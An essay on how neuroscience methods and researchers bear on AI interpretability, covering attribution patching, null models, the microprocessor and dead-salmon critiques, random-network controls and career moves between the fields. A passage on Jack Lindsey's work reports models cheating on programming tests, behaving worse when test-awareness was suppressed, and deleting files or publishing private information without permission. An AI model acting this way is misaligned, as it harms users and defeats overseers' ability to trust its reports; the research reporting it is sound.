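A localiser finds units that are more active during a task, but the task may not depend on them. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) instead used attribution patching, which estimates each neuron's effect on the answer. They made pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in activation between the prompts by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to that neuron. If the activation rises from 2 to 5 and the gradient is −0.3, the estimated effect is −0.9. One gradient calculation covers every neuron, so the method takes much less computation than patching each neuron individually.

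Evelina Fedorenko, whose group developed the sentence localiser, is a co-author. The team applied the method to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for each task by giving them their values from the alternative prompt. The average losses in accuracy were:

| Source of the ablated neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
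|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language and reasoning therefore depend on largely different neurons in these models. AlKhamissi and colleagues could not show this, because their ablations left the models unable to understand any written question. People with damage confined to the language network can often still do arithmetic, so Han and colleagues' result more closely matches what happens in humans.

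Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could make their neurons overlap even if the reasoning were different. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, had a division between language and everything else but none among the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that vocabulary alone doesn't produce the finer divisions, though GPT-2 is also much weaker in other ways. Han and colleagues report that the overlap remained informative when they controlled for similarity in meaning.

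Hanna and colleagues had found much less separation in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared whole circuits for ten tasks. Pairs of language circuits shared a median of 15% of their combined connections, compared with 11% for pairs of one language circuit and one reasoning or knowledge circuit. But language circuits did perform other language tasks better than they performed reasoning or knowledge tasks. The two studies' results may differ because of model size, or because Hanna and colleagues compared connections rather than neurons. Han and colleagues also included several versions of some tasks, such as arithmetic in different formats, which would increase the overlap within a domain.

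The choice of measure can change the conclusions even within one study. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specialised for English or Chinese in 17 models. When it ranked neurons by their estimated effect, ablating the Chinese neurons hurt every model's Chinese more than its English. Ranking neurons by activity gave different results. The only conclusion that held under both rankings was that most models have some neurons specialised for a particular language.

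### Network graphs and null models

Localisers and probes identify parts, but a brain region's function also depends on its connections. Network neuroscience treats the brain as a graph, with regions or cells as nodes and the connections between them as edges. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a paper for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, argues that interpretability researchers should adopt network neuroscience's measures and, above all, its null models. A null model is a randomised graph that keeps basic properties of the real one, such as its number of connections, to show what those properties would produce on their own.

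For example, a "small-world" network combines tight local clusters with short routes between distant nodes. Its score is:

σ = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand)

C measures how often two neighbours of a node are connected to each other, L is the average length of the shortest route between two nodes, and "rand" marks the values for the null model. If C is 0.4 against 0.1 in the null model, and L is 3 against 2.5, then σ = 4 / 1.2, or about 3.3. A score well above 1 indicates small-world structure.

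The choice of null model matters because information in a transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones. If the null model rewired connections freely, a transformer could look special merely for having layers. The null model should therefore preserve the order of the layers and the density of connections between them. The researcher also has to specify what the nodes are, which prompts to use, and what counts as a connection. Neuroscientists distinguish structural connections, correlated activity and causal influence, which roughly correspond to a transformer's weights, correlated activations and the effects of patching.

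The paper reports no experiments on transformers. It offers eight predictions and, for each, a result that would count against it:

| Idea from network neuroscience | Prediction for transformers | The prediction fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Small-world structure | It exceeds the null, and measures of highly connected "hubs" improve predictions | The score matches the null and hubs add nothing |
| Rich clubs | Hubs connect to one another unusually often and tend to be important components | Either pattern is at chance level |
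| Modularity | Tightly connected groups match known functions, such as copying | The match is at chance level |
| Communication | A mixture of routing rules predicts behaviour best | A single rule does as well |
| Motifs | The frequencies of small wiring patterns group fine-tuned models by behaviour | The groups disappear with a suitable null |
| Controllability | Nodes with high control scores are good places to steer the model | Patching identifies entirely different nodes |
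| Cost and efficiency | Trained models balance the two better than comparable alternatives | Reasonable definitions of cost remove the effect |
| Changing connectivity | Connections form recurring states linked to behaviour | The states don't predict new behaviour |

The first two are the most direct to test. A researcher could treat attention heads as nodes and patching effects as edges, then check whether the graph's structure predicts the results of new patching experiments better than the number of components does.

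These tests require researchers to make many choices, such as how strong an effect must be to count as an edge and how to treat negative effects, and each choice could change the result. The paper therefore recommends starting with two or three families of models and building two graphs for each, one from patching and one from correlated activations. A pattern that appears in only one of the two graphs may be due more to how the researcher built the graph than to how the model works.

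## Testing the tools: a microprocessor, a dead salmon and random networks

A null model shows what a method would report if there were nothing unusual to find. Researchers can also test a method on a system they already understand and check whether the results are correct. Nobody understands a brain well enough for this test, so two neuroscientists used a computer chip.

### Three games on a simulated chip

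In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari Video Game System. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation can run old video games, and researchers can inspect every transistor and wire in it.

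Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the parts needed to carry it out. An arithmetic unit might then add two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard neuroscience tools would lead towards this kind of description.

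The three "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Each game ran for ten simulated seconds with nobody playing, because the simulator was too slow and had no working controls.

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and none is specialised for a game. A neuroscientist might be tempted to call one that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", but it could be that the other games don't need its operation before their first frame. The counts may also depend on the type of lesion, since forcing a transistor off could do different damage from forcing it on.

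To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, some as neat as those of cells in the visual cortex, but none of the five they present is directly involved in setting brightness. They think the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game, which would change both the picture and the chip's activity.

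They also used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's, and a form of dimensionality reduction that describes all the transistors' activity with six patterns. The other results were:

| Method | Result | Comparison with the known design |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering the wiring diagram | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type, though some clusters match roles such as storing a value |
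| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs are almost independent, but large groups are not | Brain cells show the same pattern, and it reveals little about what the chip computes |
| Average activity of a region | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't influence the registers | The first finding is right and the second is wrong |
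| Dimensionality reduction | Some patterns follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip processes information |

Dimensionality reduction came closest to success, but Jonas and Kording could recognise the clock only because they had a list of 25 known signals to compare with the patterns. They had also chosen six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results.

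### How far the chip resembles a brain

Jonas and Kording acknowledge many differences between the chip and a brain and advise caution about generalising, but they argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor. The brain also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years.

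Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a different objection. Engineers can describe a processor as a hierarchy of modules, but nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy. If it doesn't, the explanation Jonas and Kording were looking for may be the wrong standard.

A method can also fail on a chip because it relies on something true only of brains. Averaging a region's activity, for example, makes more sense if nearby cells do similar things. The failure of tuning curves is harder to dismiss, because they can fail in any system where a third factor affects both the stimulus and the unit.

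The experiment was also narrow. The games did little more than start up, and Jonas and Kording used "classic" tools, though newer ones might have done better. They suggest making the chip repeat a single mathematical operation so that lesions would be easier to interpret. Someone who suspected the chip contained an adder could also have looked for one. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on these tools without such experiments or theories, but it doesn't show that the tools are useless.

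### Testing neuroscience on artificial networks

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist at New York University, argues that artificial neural networks are a better testing ground for neuroscience methods than a microprocessor. She points out that they are more like brains because their units add up weighted inputs and work in parallel, and because the networks learn their tasks. She and David Bau made a similar case in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023).

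Lindsay considers it an advantage for testing methods that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, because a researcher who knows the answer can steer an analysis towards it without realising. She proposes judging a method by whether its results lead to a successful new experiment. The results may make no sense, offer only a vague intuition, suggest an experiment, or suggest an experiment that then comes out as predicted.

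For example, suppose a network classifies handwritten digits in noisy images, and an analysis separates its activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If the separation is real, removing the noise patterns should improve the network's accuracy. If accuracy doesn't improve, the method's explanation is plausible but wrong. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and publish every result, including failures.

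Most artificial networks have no random noise, so they are a poor test for methods that study how noise is shared between cells. A successful prediction can also support more than one explanation. For example, removing the noise patterns might improve accuracy, as the researcher predicted, but for a different reason.

### A brain scan of a dead fish

The simplest way to test a tool against a known answer is to use it where there is nothing to find. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared its brain signal during the photographs with the signal during rest.

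They tested 8,064 voxels and counted a voxel as active if p was below 0.001, meaning that noise alone would produce such a strong result less than once in 1,000 tests. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

A threshold of 0.001 sounds strict, but it applies to each voxel separately:

expected false positives = 8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴ ≈ 99.97%

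The second line assumes that the voxels are independent, but neighbouring voxels have similar signals and the analysis blurs them together, so false positives tend to come in clusters. This may be why the salmon had 16 active voxels instead of the expected 8. A full scan has about 130,000 voxels, which would give about 130 false positives at the same threshold.

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false positive by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, each voxel needs a p-value below 0.05 / 8,064, or about 0.000006. Such a strict threshold can hide real effects. A less strict method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported results that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with k × 0.05 / 8,064. For all 16 voxels to pass, the 16th would need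 a p-value of about 0.0001 or less, ten times stricter than the original threshold. Bennett and colleagues used this method and another that limits the chance of any false positive. The researchers found no active voxels with either method, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

*Go Figure* (2025) argues that people often cite the result as proof that fMRI is unreliable, when it showed only that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons. In a longer version of the poster, Bennett and colleagues checked fMRI studies published in five journals in 2008 and found that 347 of 490 (71%) had already used a correction. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 had.

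Interpretability researchers often search more units than there were voxels in the salmon. A localiser that keeps the top 1% of units will always return some, whether or not any unit prefers sentences. Correcting for multiple comparisons also can't fix a related error that Bennett and colleagues mention, which is selecting voxels for a strong effect and then measuring that effect on the same data. Some of the chosen voxels will have shown a strong effect by chance, so the effect will look too large. The same happens if researchers select neurons and measure their importance on the same prompts.

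### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which a method explains a network that has learned nothing. Saliency maps can still look plausible after a network's weights are randomised. Probes can decode information from random networks, and sparse autoencoders can find seemingly interpretable features in them. Circuit-discovery methods can find several incompatible circuits in small random networks. Even causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm, can succeed on a random network if the matching is flexible enough.

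The paper recommends running the same analysis on many random networks and calculating:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of random networks and k is the number that score at least as well as the trained one. If a probe on the trained network is 80% accurate, and 3 of 100 random networks reach 80%, then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to get a p-value below 0.05.

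The first experiment used BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. In every layer, a probe classified reviews as positive or negative much better than chance. But in no layer did it do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

As with sparse autoencoders, the random copies can do well because their activations still carry information about the words in the input. The salmon's active voxels were noise, so stricter thresholds removed them, but neither a stricter threshold nor more data will remove the information in the random copies. The mistake is to conclude from that information that the network learned to represent sentiment.

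The BERT result also leaves open whether training taught the model anything about sentiment. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, and a difference can be real without being statistically significant.

A third experiment used the language model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time, the random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so they already held much of the geographic information. Passing them through random layers reduced R² to about 0.38, while the trained layers kept more of the information. By the end of the network, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies.

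The choice of control affects what researchers can conclude. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests what the later layers contribute. Researchers can also shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar, because a method can do so and still give the wrong explanation.

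### When several explanations fit

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence fits it and no other. The paper's main claim is that explanations are not identifiable for most of the common interpretability questions. It illustrates this with a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1.

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. The first two columns below show the results of that test. In the last two, the input is 0, but the researcher forces one component to 1:

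| | Input 1 | Input 0 | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the usual test. Scientists' common preference for the simplest explanation that fits can't identify the right one, because the two smaller circuits are equally simple and choosing either would rule out the larger one, the only circuit that passes every test. Forcing each component to 1 distinguishes the larger circuit from the other two.

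This example is easy because it has only two components and the experiments to run are obvious. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) different sets. Nobody can test them all, and the paper leaves open how to find the interventions that would separate them.

A similar problem affects methods that only read activations, since many probes or dictionaries may fit the same data. The paper recommends limiting the complexity of these explanations. Circuits with redundant paths instead need more varied interventions. Neuroscientists who model the brain with artificial networks face a version of this problem. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ask whether a network's success at reproducing brain recordings is a reason to prefer its architecture over another.

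### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which researchers estimate from data as they would any other statistical model. They first decide which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation to allow and how to measure errors. The score for an explanation e is:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

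D measures the difference between the two answers. If D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the four columns of the table count equally, the circuit with only A scores 0.25 and the circuit with both components scores 0. If only the first two columns counted, every circuit in the table would score 0.

Researchers would then report the best score, how much the result varies across different prompts or random seeds, and how it compares with suitable controls. If several explanations score equally well, they would report all of them. In the example, someone who had run only the usual test should say that A alone, B alone or both together could explain the output.

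Under the proposal, a researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but the choice would be visible. If at least one candidate explanation answers every question correctly, dropping questions can't make an explanation identifiable, because every explanation that passed before will still pass.

Some researchers believe that a network implements one true algorithm and may dislike the idea that the best explanation depends on the questions asked. The paper argues that they too need evidence that singles out the algorithm. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to find ideas worth testing. That seems sensible, since discovering the car neuron in InceptionV1 did not require a p-value, but researchers could abuse the exemption by calling a study exploratory and then presenting its findings as established.

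### Five principles for inferring a mechanism

In 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed a different set of safeguards, based on the history of neuroscience. They start from the premise that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, then give five principles for moving from a measurement to a mechanism. They don't discuss the microprocessor, but it is a useful example:

| Principle | Applied to the microprocessor |
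|---|---|
| Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis | Adders and registers may explain more than single transistors |
| Separate information that is present from information the system uses | A transistor's tuning to brightness doesn't mean that it helps to set brightness |
| Separate the fact that a part matters from what it does | A lesion that stops Donkey Kong doesn't reveal that the transistor belongs to an adder |
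| Work out how the parts depend on one another | The decoder controls which registers supply the arithmetic unit |
| Look for what stays the same under different conditions, then reconsider the unit | A chip with different transistors could follow the same instructions |

For the last principle, Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even when different components carried it out. In such cases, the algorithm may be a better unit of explanation than the components. Hu and colleagues expect researchers to go back and forth between the principles, and a single study may address only some of them.

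Both proposals include the warnings that decoding information doesn't show that a network uses it, that an ablation doesn't reveal a component's role, and that different methods can divide the same network into different parts. Either proposal would lead to much the same experiment on the network with two paths. The mouse experiment on motor planning, which Hu and colleagues admire, took the same approach. It silenced both sides of the cortex as well as one, which in statistical terms added a question and left fewer explanations that fitted the results.

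Hu and colleagues' advice differs from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* most in how a researcher would know when to stop. Hu and colleagues set no statistical threshold and don't require a random network as a control, so someone could follow their advice and still overestimate what training contributed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* provides both checks but gives less guidance on what experiment to try next. It also accepts different explanations for different purposes, while Hu and colleagues look for an organisation that stays stable as conditions change.

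### Whether practice has changed

Random controls predate both proposals. Natural language processing researchers were comparing probes with random networks by 2018. A 2024 study added formal hypothesis tests to the search for circuits. Recent work on sparse autoencoders and localisers has also used random weights, random units or shuffled labels, often to challenge earlier claims.

These habits haven't become universal. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers who test causal abstractions typically report a single accuracy figure with no estimate of uncertainty. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field still lacked a general logic for inferring mechanisms from results. Neither paper counts how many published studies use adequate controls, as Bennett and colleagues did for fMRI, so the size of the change is unknown.

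Neuroscience's record suggests that correcting flawed methods could be slow. A Scientific American blog post credits the dead salmon study with changing how researchers think about corrections for multiple comparisons, but a 2016 study found that some standard fMRI procedures still produced too many false positives. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) estimates that more than 3,000 studies were affected by circular reasoning, which presents existing knowledge as a new discovery.

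In both fields, the effort of running controls is a poor excuse for skipping them. Every major fMRI package already included a correction for multiple comparisons when Bennett and colleagues scanned the salmon, and they suspected that researchers avoided it for fear of losing their results. Many interpretability controls are also easy to run, since shuffling labels or randomising part of a network doesn't require retraining the network. But a researcher with an appealing explanation has the same reason to avoid these controls, since they might undermine it.

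## Neuroscientists who moved into interpretability

Researchers who change fields can also bring methods and cautions with them. A biography shows only that they had the chance to do so. The evidence is better when the same idea or measure appears in their work both before and after the move.

### Sussillo, Morcos and Bricken

David Sussillo is the clearest example of a neuroscientist who moved into interpretability. He joined Larry Abbott's group at Columbia University in 2006, after his first lab there threw him out. In a memoir excerpt in The Transmitter article *David Sussillo on persistence, luck and the bonds between life and work*, he recalls that Abbott, a former physicist, tested all his ideas about neural networks in a simulation with sliders and moving graphs. If a simulation failed, they could rewind it, change a setting and immediately see the difference.

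Together they developed FORCE learning, a way of training chaotic recurrent networks, in which a tiny change to the starting state can lead to completely different activity. They exposed the network to a strong, regular pattern until its activity matched the pattern's rhythm, then gradually guided it towards the behaviour they wanted. Sussillo exaggerates when he writes that nobody believed anyone could train recurrent networks, since LSTMs date from 1997. But FORCE learning did let neuroscientists train a network on the same task as an animal and then study how the network solved it. Sussillo did this by searching for the network's fixed points. He took this method to Google Brain, where he helped apply it to networks that classified reviews. He has since worked at Reality Labs, Meta's headset and wearables division.

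Ari Morcos made the move more quickly. According to AI Engineer's *Ari Morcos*, he studied how neurons integrate information during decisions, finished a Harvard doctorate in neurobiology in 2016, and then went to DeepMind. By 2018 he had led the ablation tests of selective units, in which both the question and the measure came from neuroscience. Morcos later co-founded DatologyAI, which selects and improves training data, so any further influence he has on interpretability will probably come from his published work.

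Trenton Bricken is only partly a neuroscientist. His Harvard doctorate was in systems biology, and his earlier projects included gene editing and vaccine design. But he was also a visiting researcher at Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen works, according to the biographical note *Trenton Bricken*. *Trenton Bricken CV* says he joined Anthropic in January 2023 to work on "disentangling superposition using sparse coding". "Sparse coding" is the neuroscientists' name for the method. *Towards Monosemanticity*, with Bricken as first author, appeared that autumn. His dissertation, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), treats sparsity as a property shared by brains and AI.

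Sparse autoencoders would probably have reached language models without Bricken, since Cunningham and colleagues published the same basic method that autumn. His history is good evidence that Anthropic's team knew where the idea came from, but weaker evidence that they needed someone with his background to find it.

### Lindsey, Fang and Shai

Jack Lindsey writes in his biographical note, *Jack Lindsey*, that he did his doctorate at Columbia's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, where he studied how changes in the connections between brain cells produce learning. He joined Anthropic in about 2024 and now leads its "model psych" team, which studies things like personality, emotion and introspection in language models. In *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), his father, the podcast's host, asked how studying animal brains qualified him for this. "I'm not sure it does," he replied.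 He then explained that neuroscientists think a lot about how networks of cells work together to control movement or make decisions, and that he applies similar thinking to how a language model does arithmetic or recalls a fact.

The experiments Lindsey describes resemble those of systems neuroscience. In one, a model repeatedly failed at a programming task, and a pattern of activity associated with desperation grew stronger with each failure. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the model reported that it had failed instead of cheating on the tests. When they strengthened it, the model cheated more. In another experiment, they suppressed an earlier Claude model's pattern for recognising that it was being tested, and the model behaved worse. In both cases, the researchers recorded activity and then intervened on it, as in the mouse experiments on motor planning. But researchers without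 Lindsey's training run such experiments too, so the design alone doesn't prove that it came from neuroscience.

These interventions show that the patterns affect behaviour, but calling them "desperation" is still an interpretation. Everyday psychology can also lead researchers to look for the wrong emotion, for example if they expect only distress to cause trouble. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes deleted files or published private information without permission, and positive emotions rose beforehand. Steering the model away from positive emotions made it more likely to stop and reconsider.

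People's moods can last for hours, but Anthropic's researchers found no evidence that Claude's assistant character has an emotional state held in persistent activity. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* explains that the model represents whichever emotion is relevant to the current token. This is consistent with the programming experiment, because a transformer can reread its failed attempts at every step, so "desperation" could grow with each failure without any lasting mood.

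Ching Fang moved more recently, joining the interpretability company Goodfire full-time in November 2025. She now uses interpretability to study AI models built for science. For her doctorate at the same Columbia centre, she modelled how the hippocampus stores memories of events. She also studied key-value memory, in which a cue (the key) retrieves stored content (the value). Attention heads in transformers work similarly. As a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, she co-wrote a 2025 paper on how transformers learn from rewards described in their input, without changes to their weights. Memory links her earlier and later work, but computer scientists use key-value memory too, so it isn't clear that she brought the idea from neuroscience.

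Adam Shai, who co-founded the research organisation Simplex, trained in neuroscience, but his work on belief states started from computational mechanics instead. The linear map he fitted to activations resembles brain decoding, but it is also a standard statistical method that he could have learned in almost any science.

Sussillo, Lindsey and Fang all trained in theoretical neuroscience at Columbia. Lindsey jokes that his branch is "the fake neuroscience" because its practitioners never touch a brain. They build mathematical models and analyse data that others have recorded, so moving to artificial networks is a smaller change for them than for someone who implants electrodes. Six well-known careers are too few to show whether this is true more generally.

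### Founders from outside neuroscience

Many of the people who shaped interpretability had no training in neuroscience. Olah was at Google Brain early in his career, according to Longterm Wiki's *Chris Olah*. Brian Wandell, a vision scientist, influenced Olah's team without changing jobs, by pressing them about tuning curves. Conversations and reading may therefore have mattered as much as recruiting neuroscientists, at least at the start.

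Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, studied mathematics. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he described mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to be "the biology of AI", a study of structures that emerge in training and may be too complex to understand fully. He mentioned neuroscientists mainly for contrast, because they have much poorer access to what they study. For Nanda, biology offers a realistic idea of what success would look like, but it doesn't have to supply the methods.

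### Who AI companies hire

In *Now hiring*, an article for the news site Semafor, Jones (2025) called neuroscientist the hottest job at AI companies. She gave two main reasons for the demand. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so companies hope that studying it will help them build more efficient AI. Neuroscience also has tested techniques for investigating why a network makes a particular decision.

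Neither of the recent hires in Jones's article works on interpretability. Aldo Battista, who had studied how people make choices, such as what to eat for dinner, left New York University for Meta in September 2025. He works on the networks that recommend content on social media, and likes being able to see at once whether users prefer a change. Matthew Law came to OpenAI from a research job at Stanford and works on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jones doesn't describe him as a neuroscientist. She gives no hiring totals, so the article doesn't show how many neuroscientists have moved into AI or how many of them went into interpretability.

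Neuroscientists at AI companies do a wide range of work. Kim Stachenfeld, a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, works on AI-inspired models of the brain and uses AI to analyse brain data, according to The Transmitter's *Kim Stachenfeld*. Her colleague Stephanie Chan, who also has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, works closer to interpretability. She studies how transformers learn from examples in a prompt, which is research on how AI works but doesn't always require looking inside the model. Counting all these people as interpretability researchers would greatly exaggerate the movement between the fields.

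High salaries and cuts to public funding lead researchers to leave universities for industry. Jones reports high salaries at AI companies and The Transmitter's June 2025 estimate that the National Institutes of Health (the main US funder of medical research) had lost $323 million in neuroscience grants. Funding was still uncertain in 2026. Patrick Mineault, a computational neuroscientist, attended the August meeting of the BRAIN Initiative, a large US research programme. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026), he called the mood "febrile" and mentioned unstable funding among several shocks to the field.

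Most of the moves into interpretability that people cite came before the 2025 cuts, so the cuts can't explain them. Morcos went to DeepMind in 2016, Bricken joined Anthropic in 2023, and Lindsey followed in about 2024. Fang moved during 2025, but the timing doesn't show why. Lindsey has said one of his reasons was that real neuroscience is "way too hard", largely because recording from a brain is so difficult. He added that, even with complete access to a language model, his team still doesn't really understand what is going on inside it.

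### Olah's appeal at Cosyne

Olah made much the same argument in his March 2026 keynote at Cosyne, the largest conference in computational and systems neuroscience, which drew 1,366 people to Lisbon. At his request, the organisers did not put the talk on YouTube. The description of the talk in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* is one neuroscientist's account, published about a month later and based partly on notes taken in the dark.

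According to this account, Olah appeared by video because of Anthropic's difficulties with the US Department of War. He warned the audience not to expect a standard keynote because AI's place in history was too precarious. His fears included misaligned AI, new weapons, authoritarian governments and the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration. He said people had "two to three years" to make a difference, but the account's writer couldn't remember what he said would happen after that.

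Olah then argued that language models no longer merely parrot text. The writer explains his point by comparing a model to a machine that engineers are trying to keep in the air for as long as possible. Better springs and parachutes help for a while, but eventually the machine has to fly. Similarly, a model can't keep improving at prediction forever without some understanding. Olah also described Anthropic's research on emotions. Throughout the talk, he told his audience of neuroscientists that they could help his field understand what it was making. Near the end, he showed a photograph of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who had fled fascist Europe with his family, and said he felt a kinship with him.

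After the talk, the audience applauded an openly hostile question, and people posted memes in the conference chat. Someone at a dinner afterwards thought the memes were in poor taste and that Olah had seemed stressed. Cosyne had already held a panel on the relationship between neuroscience and AI in 2024, which Brain Inspired's *BI 187* (2024) reproduces.

The writer objected to parts of the appeal other than Olah's technical points. It seemed self-important for AI researchers to claim the right to make decisions for so many other people. The writer also found the intelligence of worms more interesting than superhuman intelligence, and thought that if the world really had only a few years left, it would be a shame not to spend some of them appreciating other things.

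The reception is weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general think of interpretability. According to the writer, researchers who were mainly interested in intelligence have mostly gone into AI, where there is more money. If so, the people most likely to accept Olah's argument had already left neuroscience. Lindsey is one of them, since easier access was a big part of why he moved.

### What a neuroscientist adds

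In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue optimistically that neuroscience could help make AI safe and is underused for this purpose. They evaluate seven proposals, one of which is to use neuroscience methods in interpretability and then apply the improved methods to brains. Most of the others involve simulating brains, imitating them or training AI on brain data. For example, researchers could train a model to respond as an animal's sensory system does, use interpretability to find out what makes it robust, and build those features into AI. In that plan, interpretability researchers help neuroscientists as much as neuroscientists help them. Because Mineault and colleagues wrote for neuroscientists and potential funders, and describe many of the proposals as embryonic, their paper is better evidence of what neuroscience might contribute than of what it has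 contributed.

Neuroscience's contribution to AI as a whole looks modest so far. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra analysed citations between the two fields and found a connection that is growing but narrow. Neuroscience takes mostly tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte adds that the machinery of recent AI draws surprisingly little on neuroscience. Interpretability may be an exception, because it has taken tools as well. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with Sussillo, describes the fields as having diverged. The magazine's caption suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still reveal something useful to AI in the long term.

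The Transmitter's *Trading places* credits neuroscientists with bringing many tools to interpretability, including tuning curves, similarity analysis, nonlinear dynamics and ablation. But it says machine-learning researchers often reinvent such tools on their own, which makes a neuroscientist's knowledge of them less valuable. The tools also have limits. There are too many combinations of neurons to ablate them all, an intervention can make the wrong part of a network look responsible for a behaviour, and a simplified picture of the activations that works on the training data can fail on data of a different kind.

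Knowing when to distrust a result might be more useful than knowing how to run the analysis. *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels but can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use patients' headaches to predict how much the drug will help them, but treating the headaches with Tylenol should not change the benefit. Someone who has learned to ask whether a prediction still holds after an intervention will be slower to trust a successful probe. Morcos's test of selective units is the best evidence that a neuroscientist brought this kind of doubt to interpretability.

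Neuroscientists don't always practise this caution. According to the same essay, machine-learning researchers and a few philosophers have recognised the limits of these tools, but neuroscientists have largely ignored them in their discussions. A background in neuroscience may help researchers make good inferences, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, and researchers can also learn to separate causes from correlations in fields such as economics and medicine.

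*Model reduction as interpretability* argues that researchers in both fields build detailed descriptions of a system and hope that understanding will follow, even when the description is too complex for anyone to grasp. It proposes replacing the detailed model with a simpler one that keeps the behaviour of interest. The line attractor that Sussillo helped find in review classifiers shows both the appeal and the limits of this approach, since it was easy to grasp but could not account for the phrase "not bad".

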